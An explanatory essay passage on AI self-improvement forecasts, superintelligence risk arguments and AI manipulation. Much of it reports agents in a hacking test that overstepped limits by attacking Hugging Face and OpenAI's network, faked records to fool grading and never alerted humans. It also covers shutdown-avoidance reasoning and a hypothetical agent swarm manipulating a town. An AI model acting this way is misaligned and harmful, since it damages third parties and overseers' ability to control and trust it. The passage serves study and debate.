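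METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

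Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. To explain the removal, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

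Anthropic's staff reported a far bigger effect. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, all the work together takes about half as long. Even if that 55 percent took no time at all, the work would be done only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45 percent would still take as long as before.

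METR has also tested directly whether AI can improve AI, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to beat a record that already reflected 78 rounds of human effort. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Small gains are unsurprising after so much human work on the record, but they fall far short of an AI redesigning itself.

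Before these results, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed recursive self-improvement and that progress was not accelerating. Epoch and METR have since found acceleration. His narrower claim, that no system sustains self-improvement on its own, still stands. METR reported that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life". El Louadi also cites a test on which yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores on that test cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum.

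### Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Suppose that AI takes 12 months to double some measure of its capability, such as its time horizon. If each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. All the doublings together, however many there are, fit within

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, progress continues but slows. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes.

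| Each doubling takes | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 12 | 22 | 40 | 54 |
| as long as the last | 12 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 12 | 26 | 89 | 312 |

After two doublings, the three cases differ by only a few months. After ten, when capability has grown about a thousandfold, the fastest case has taken four and a half years and the slowest 26. No real machine could double infinitely many times in five years, because chips and electricity would run out, but ten rapid doublings would still be a dramatic change.

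Better AI makes research faster, but each further doubling may need more research than the last. The ratio is above 1 if the amount of research needed grows by a larger factor than the speed of research. If a doubling needs 20 percent more research than the last and research runs 50 percent faster, the ratio is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. If it needs 80 percent more at the same speed, the ratio is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2.

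In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvement gets harder as the easy ideas run out. His main example comes from economists who studied computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that better hardware often brings only modest gains. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength. A single bottleneck, such as experiments that take months, can also slow down an otherwise fast process. He thinks that predictions of sustained acceleration need strong evidence, and that Good and Bostrom did not supply it.

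The chip example leaves room for AI progress to accelerate. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed about 15 percent more research than the one before. If AI research got harder at the same rate, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of capability sped up research by more than 15 percent. Nobody knows whether AI research does get harder at that rate. Thorstad's point about chess also applies here, since a system that scores twice as high on some measure may be much less than twice as useful to researchers.

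METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. We also can't tell from the doubled pace which row of the table we are in. A tool that sped up every researcher once and then never improved would produce the same first-year jump as the start of an intelligence explosion. We would need several more years of data, or a look at what Anthropic removed, to tell them apart.

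### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if test scores keep rising. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, such as a new kind of model, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Test scores track the first stage. The other two depend on customers, laws, training and the redesign of whole organisations, and they expect these stages to take decades.

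Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came about forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. In hospitals and courts, the harm that mistakes can do slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

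They also think tests mislead predictably, because the easier a skill is to test, the less it tends to resemble the work professionals actually do. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates in the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering the law, which language models are good at. Naam's figures fit this pattern well.

Their predictions that AI will have no clear advantage over trained people at forecasting and persuasion could turn out wrong. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing forecasting contest between people and models, found that the best human forecasters were still ahead. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so we may soon know whether the forecasting prediction holds. The persuasion prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, so an experiment that tests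 it must leave listeners worse off if they agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption has proved more accurate than most people's impressions of AI would suggest. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But across all the companies it surveyed, the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. Wang's post also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the practical gaps he considers minor are much of what they expect to take decades.

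Slow adoption is less of a limit on AI research, though. A hospital may need years to trust a new model, but an AI company can use one as soon as it has been trained, and Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and law firms but wrong about AI companies. They also argue that AI researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas, so much more research may produce little extra progress. METR's findings are evidence against this, but they cover only one company over one year.

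### Is the current method enough?

In mid-2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was "no way in hell" superintelligence could happen within two years, according to TechRadar's *Meta launches new superintelligence division*. LeCun has long argued that a language model learns mostly from text, while even a cat learns how the physical world works by watching and acting in it. He also argues that a system that produces its answer piece by piece will go wrong in long answers. If it has a 1 percent chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, it will get through 100 steps without one only 37 percent of the time.

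The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the system never corrects its mistakes. Models can now run their own code, detect failures and try again. Horizons could hardly have grown from 30 seconds to 12 hours if errors went uncorrected. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer with METR's tasks or with mathematics, since neither requires a model to handle objects.

Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from conventional software added to the language models, such as programs that run code and check results, and not from making the models bigger. If he is right, companies can't count on getting superintelligence by spending more on bigger models. How close superintelligence is depends less on which component produced the progress than on whether the combination works in fields without automatic checks. Marcus doubts that it does. His example of a task that METR's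 graph doesn't cover is watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Published forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, and most of them are not about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Naam, it projected that AI would be doing months-long software tasks by now and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027, on a scale like METR's. Naam thinks it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the same scenario by how much AI speeds up research, and finds events several months ahead of it. Both assessments can be true if AI helps researchers a great deal but can't finish much real work alone.

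thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's figures and found Claude leading its internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's projection depends on Anthropic's own ratings and on the trend continuing. OpenAI, which also has a product to promote, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

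In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on two written tests and play an old video game. The general system must also assemble a model car, so the later date depends partly on robotics. A machine could meet either set of criteria and still fall far short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

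In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about a more demanding milestone, an AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

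The experts give the event an 80 percent chance by 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, so they put it at roughly 40 percent by 2050. The institute has since said that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Even without adjusting for that, a chance of about 40 percent within the next 24 years is far from the result of Etzioni's 2016 survey, in which more than nine in ten respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out, though the panel was judging a lesser event than superintelligence.

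## Why would superintelligence be dangerous, and has any part of that been seen?

A superintelligence that did what people wanted would be enormously useful, whenever it arrived. The worry is that it would do something else and that nobody could stop it. Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence*, Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Their versions differ in detail but share four premises:

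1. People can't specify exactly what they want, so a very capable machine may well end up pursuing something they don't want.
2. Whatever its goal, the machine will usually have reasons to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down or changing it.
3. A machine far more capable than people could defeat their attempts to correct it.
4. People will build such machines.

If all four premises are true, people should expect to lose control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also includes Good's intelligence explosion in the argument. A sudden jump in capability would leave people less time to notice a problem, but all four premises could hold even if progress were slow.

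Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had come true. For the period up to 2070, his estimates were:

- People become able to build such systems: 65%
- They have strong incentives to build them: 80%
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%
- Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%
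- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10. Someone who put both of the 40 percent steps at 80 would get about 20 percent. Moderate disagreements about one or two steps can therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk.

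### Which premises do the critics deny?

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real example from about ten years ago, in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

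Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that she doesn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. A superintelligence would certainly understand those values, but con artists understand honesty and still deceive people. Mitchell needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would act on the values it understands.

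An essay in Breakthrough Journal also rejects the premise, on the grounds that the idea of "misalignment" is incoherent. People call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. The essay adds that there is no single human will for a machine to follow, since armies are already building AI weapons to kill people. This is a good objection to promises of a machine aligned with "humanity". But people who disagree about most things can still agree that they don't want a machine to take power from all of them.

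LeCun denies that machines will try to preserve themselves, because evolution gave people their fear of death and machines did not evolve. Russell replies that a robot told to fetch coffee needs no fear of death, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch first raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99 to 100 percent, so a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee will disable it.

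When Russell made this argument in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goal. In the example, a penalty worth a twentieth of a coffee is enough to stop the robot disabling the switch, because it would lose 0.05 to gain 0.01. But the robot could still lock the door or talk the person into going home, and the designer would have to anticipate those too. LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a survival instinct, but his safeguards work only if people can specify what they want well enough, and the argument starts from the difficulty of doing that.

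How much a machine would gain by taking over a power station also depends on the size of its task. A robot that has to fetch one coffee would gain almost nothing, while a machine with a huge, open-ended goal might gain a lot.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that a machine would overcome people's attempts to correct it, since they expect people with good tools to keep control. Brooks and Etzioni denied only that anyone would build such a machine soon. Pinker thinks nobody has to build a dangerous one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2016 that people would notice if a machine was trying to wipe them out and would turn it off.

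### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which means they worked through tasks on their own with software tools. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

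Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July, agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in these messages were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of what the agents did. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6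 Sol, which was already publicly available.

OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and much of their effort came from a mistake about how OpenAI would mark it. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the marking software would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for this, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in their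 flags without attacking Hugging Face.

To find out why the agents attacked, METR had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. An agent could have several motives. The model found that 97 hoped to access the marking software or learn how it worked, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 were interested in logins or computing resources that the group could share, and 21 were interested in helping other agents. METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the marking, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions.

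Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation, although the agent that objected had shared other people's Hugging Face logins. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

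Agents also faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of their activity, apparently as trials. When they gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the grading software. METR found very little reasoning by the agents about how to deceive people.

These findings about motive are tentative. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also set the period for the investigation, and that period ended before the agents took control of part of OpenAI's network.

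### Early loss of control, or a badly run test?

Hundreds of AI systems worked together for days on something their makers didn't want, and many of them wrote that it was out of bounds. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it may be the last one people get.

The essay in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They had learned to cheat in training, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it worked out what it could do.

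OpenAI's technical report supports much of this explanation. During training, an agent told to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead. The training system rewarded the copying, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, the model attacked outside systems less than 1 percent as often when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

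Poor security also gave the agents more time. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were doing the same, but the staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

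This explanation is probably right, but it also fits the first premise of the argument for danger. Nobody at OpenAI set out to teach a model to attack other companies. OpenAI rewarded results, and the agents learned ways of getting them that it hadn't intended, whether or not they had wills of their own. The incident also poses a difficulty for Mitchell's argument, because the agents could state the rule they were breaking and broke it anyway.

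The evidence about self-preservation is more favourable to LeCun. The agents collected logins and computing resources well beyond what their tasks required, as Bostrom would expect. But some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that its chances were already near zero and that sacrifice was therefore "rational". This doesn't look like an instinct to survive, but it is compatible with Bostrom's argument that a machine protects itself only as long as that helps it reach its goal.

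People stopped the agents, so the incident was not a full loss of control. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI then began shutting down the test. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice what the agents had been doing since 8 July, and these agents were far from superintelligent.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation and without some of its safeguards. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

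Breakthrough Journal's essay points out that the best-known incidents all happened in training or testing, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That is reassuring for people who use chatbots, but less reassuring about the AI companies, which have to run their most capable models without some safeguards to find out what those models can do. The comparison between Astra and Sol also gives no sign that more capable models are better at staying within their task.

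### Could people stop in time?

A common reply to the loss-of-control argument is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had made a series of bad decisions. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In their reconstruction, people could intervene by:

- refusing to build a superintelligence,
- keeping control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs,
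- refusing to automate the whole economy,
- keeping it away from weapons of mass destruction,
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat.

Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2023, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to keep people alive.

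Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into systems meant to be closed to it, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. This is plausible, but they get these abilities largely from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The Manhattan Project showed that even brilliant planners need factories, and Richards and colleagues are probably right that a machine would need people for some time. But needing power stations would only give the machine a reason to keep them running. It wouldn't give the machine a reason to let people decide how the power is used.

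Swoboda and colleagues see more hope in not building superintelligence. For that to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and then cooperate to stop everyone else from building one. In 2025 they thought both were doubtful, because models had gained abilities that their makers didn't predict, and no leading AI company had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for that institute.

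AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training that summer and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it started on 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. According to Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within set limits in internal tests.

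These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, so Swoboda and colleagues were too pessimistic if they meant that no company would ever stop. The shelved release best supports Pinker's side, because OpenAI found a problem in a finished model and withheld the model from the public. But a check before release comes after the model exists, when the company can already be using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models inside the company, and most of them ran on one that OpenAI never intended to release.

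Most of the pauses also followed incidents, and each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its own scale, though it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Swoboda and colleagues expected this kind of competitive pressure. The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks, but they don't show that all the companies would stop together for years.

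The alarm on 27 June shows another weakness in the checkpoints argument, which is that people may not use a chance to prevent a disaster. OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the attack and didn't take it, because they didn't understand how serious the problem was. Recognising the danger may also get harder as models improve. The agents in July spent much of their effort working out how OpenAI would mark them, and a model that does this well could pass a safety test without being safe.

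### The missing scenario

Critics also complain that people who predict extinction can't say how it would happen. After Coxon left Anthropic, Natalie Kitroeff, a host of the New York Times podcast *The Daily*, asked him for a concrete scenario. According to the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, Coxon called this "a tough question", then suggested that a future version of Claude could hack into a military drone and use it to kill people. Zuckerman was unimpressed, partly because the scenario would only work if the US government made armed drones accessible over the public internet. He found it much easier to describe how AI could lead to a dystopia by degrading the information people depend on.

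More careful attempts to explain how AI might cause extinction have problems too. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined several ways this could happen. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought AI might cause extinction by secretly making huge amounts of very strong greenhouse gases. The objection in a Breakthrough Journal essay is that an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could presumably also build more warheads.

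The usual reply, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has often made, is that you can predict losing to a stronger player without predicting the moves. The rating system used in chess makes this precise. If your opponent's rating is d points above yours, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Against a program rated 800 points higher, your expected score is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. You would be foolish to bet on yourself just because nobody can tell you how you will lose. Anyone who could predict the program's every move could play as well as it does.

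The reply is effective against anyone who treats the lack of a scenario as proof of safety. The Hugging Face incident gives it some support. A prediction in June that 700 agents would attack another company to learn about a check that didn't exist would have sounded absurd. A detailed scenario is also less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, because every added detail must also come true. And an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, so the argument doesn't depend on a method of killing everyone.

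But chess ratings come from many games between players who are known to be trying to win. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and the first two premises are meant to establish that the machine would be playing against people at all. Chess players also start with equal pieces. A strong player who starts with an extra queen can beat a program that would otherwise crush him, and people would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. A scenario is useful here because its proposer has to explain how the machine would get hold of these, and Coxon's drone scenario doesn't explain that.

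## How can a system without general intelligence manipulate people?

The central argument for worrying about manipulation is that a machine able to change the minds of the people who run factories would not need to seize the factories. Manipulation requires much less of the machine than a takeover does. The best-known versions of this argument come from Harari, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Russell, who also wrote one of the standard warnings about superintelligence.

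### Stories, counterfeit people and clicks

Harari's version is the broadest. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), he argued that money, laws, human rights and religions exist because people tell one another stories and believe them. More than 90 percent of money is just information on computers, and it has value because people trust what bankers and finance ministers say about it. If institutions consist of shared stories, a machine that tells stories better than people do could change those institutions without force or feelings of its own.

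At Davos in January 2026, he went further and said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law and religion, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He argued that people came to dominate the planet because words let thousands of strangers cooperate, for example in an army, and that AI will soon use words better than people do.

Harari moves too quickly from the claim that institutions are made of words to the claim that AI could take them over. A court ruling consists of words, but it matters because a judge had the authority to make it and the police will enforce it. A chatbot that writes better rulings does not gain that authority. Harari's stronger point is that authority depends on belief, so anyone who could change enough beliefs could change who has it. Whether AI can do that depends on how persuasive it is, and its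 ability to write well doesn't show that it is persuasive enough.

Dennett took up Harari's concerns a few weeks later in The Atlantic, as Schliesser noted in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). He argued that AI threatens trust between people online. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote without testing it because forgeries are rare, and people online have similarly mostly assumed that whoever answers them is human. AI lets anyone make what Dennett called counterfeit people, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He thought they would either exploit people's fears to talk them into policies that left them open to further manipulation, or lead people to stop paying attention altogether. Even reliable detection would not restore the old trust, because people would still have to check. Harari wanted a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI,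 while Dennett wanted to ban counterfeit people outright, with severe penalties for anyone who removed the watermarks that would identify them.

Some philosophers who commented at Daily Nous thought Dennett's warning conflicted with his own theory of belief. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict what it does. They asked why a chatbot should count as counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a believer. Another commenter replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. His warning requires only that a chatbot can mislead someone who thinks she is talking to a human being, and it could do that even if it had beliefs in his sense.

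Russell's version requires the least capable software, since it need not use language. In *Human Compatible* he considers a recommender system set to maximise clicks. He argues that changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict works better than showing them what they already like, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) he adds that a feed can nudge somebody hundreds of times a day, so even tiny nudges could add up to a large change. He concedes that this conclusion comes from mathematical models, and that only the social media companies have access to the data that could test it.

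### Feeds ranked for engagement

In a feed ranked by predicted clicks, the software estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, puts the likeliest posts at the top, records what she does, and uses that record to adjust its next estimates. It needs no information about whether a post is true or what the user believes.

Suppose such a feed has only two kinds of post, neutral ones and ones that provoke outrage. The user clicks on neutral posts 30 percent of the time, however many she sees. She clicks on the first outrage post with a probability of 25 percent, and each one she sees raises that by 2 percentage points, up to a maximum of 60. Over 30 rounds, the expected number of clicks is

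neutral posts only: 30 × 0.30 = 9

outrage posts only: (0.25 + 0.27 + … + 0.59) + 12 × 0.60 ≈ 14.8.

A system that maximises the next click always shows neutral posts, because the user starts out clicking on 30 percent of them and only 25 percent of outrage posts. It gets 9 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks shows outrage posts from the start and gets about 14.8. By the end, the user clicks on outrage posts more than twice as often as she did at first. The system has changed her using only a rule for how click rates respond to what it shows, with no model of persuasion.

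Whether a system manipulates the user can depend on how far ahead it plans. Outrage posts get fewer clicks at first and catch up only after six rounds, when either choice has produced 1.8 clicks. A system that plans five rounds ahead will therefore leave the user alone, while one that plans seven rounds ahead will not. But a system that doesn't plan can reach the same result by accident. If it tries three outrage posts as an experiment, the user's chance of clicking on a fourth is 31 percent, and from then on outrage is also the better choice for getting the next click.

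The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that people come to like outrage more as they see more of it. If this user got bored with it, neither system would have a reason to show her more. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues argue more generally that training a recommender for long-run results gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. But this incentive can be countered. In their simulations, a recommender still held users' attention when it was made to keep their preferences close to how they would have changed without it.

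Whether the feeds people use plan in this way is an empirical question. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reported that YouTube and Meta, among others, seemed to be considering a switch to long-term measures of success and more powerful trial-and-error training. One of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait, which gets the next click but annoys people later. This change could create the incentive that Russell worries about. Engineers could produce the same effect without any planning in the software if they keep adjusting a feed and retain whichever version earns the most over several months.

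A feed full of extreme posts would not prove manipulation, since the system may show those posts only because people are likely to click on them. A better test would be to change the feed and measure whether the same people's tastes change more than they would have anyway. Companies could run that test on their own users, but a company that found evidence of manipulation would have good reasons not to publish it.

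### Cheap text, images and accounts

A feed can only rank material that already exists, but general-purpose models have made it much cheaper to produce posts, fake photographs and the accounts that publish them. An influence operation used to need an office full of people writing in shifts, and even a well-funded one could have little detectable effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

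More material may not have helped. A commenter on Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* objected that millions of people already produce political content every day for free. Pierre Lemieux, who wrote the post, answered that a hundred million bots repeating a claim would make it seem more believable, since people tend to judge by what comes easily to mind. The commenter replied that "attention is scarce, not text" and asked where those bots would find readers, given that many publications had closed their comment sections, partly to escape trolls and much cruder bots.

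This is a good objection to mass production alone. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues describe something harder to ignore, which they call a malicious AI swarm. It is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared aim while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. The paper's many co-authors include Bostrom and Marcus, who usually disagree about AI.

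An operator who wanted to turn a town against a new hospital might use a swarm of AI agents. The agents would first map who talks to whom in the town and find groups that already distrust the council. They would join those groups under invented names, with realistic photographs and local slang, and spend weeks discussing football and parking. Then they would begin to complain about the hospital, each in a different tone, and like one another's posts. When one agent's version of the complaint got more replies, the other agents would adopt it. Software for detecting fake accounts mostly looks for accounts that behave too much alike, so it could miss agents that behave differently from one another.

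The townspeople see what looks like agreement among independent neighbours, which is normally good evidence. Suppose a resident thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that each neighbour who vouches for it or denies it is right 60 percent of the time. One neighbour who vouches for it raises the odds to 60:40, or 1.5 to 1. Ten who have checked independently raise them to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. If the ten accounts belong to one operator who is no better informed than a neighbour, the odds should rise only to 1.5 to 1, and if the operator is lying they should not move at all. A resident who takes the accounts for ten independent neighbours is reasoning correctly, but from the wrong number of sources.

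A swarm can therefore manipulate people without writing better than they do, as long as it can get into their conversations and pass as a crowd. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown that hundreds of copies can divide up work with no person directing them. That attack wasn't an attempt to win over a town, though, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional. They would expect less damage if platforms stopped rewarding coordinated posting or if people moved to smaller groups and news outlets they trust. Exposing a swarm might not undo the damage, since people who learn that some of their neighbours were fake may start to doubt the real ones.

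A swarm can also reach people indirectly, through chatbots. AI companies train chatbots on text from the web, so an operator can publish many online articles meant for the companies' software rather than for readers. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already does this, because it repeats its articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

### Conversation fitted to one person

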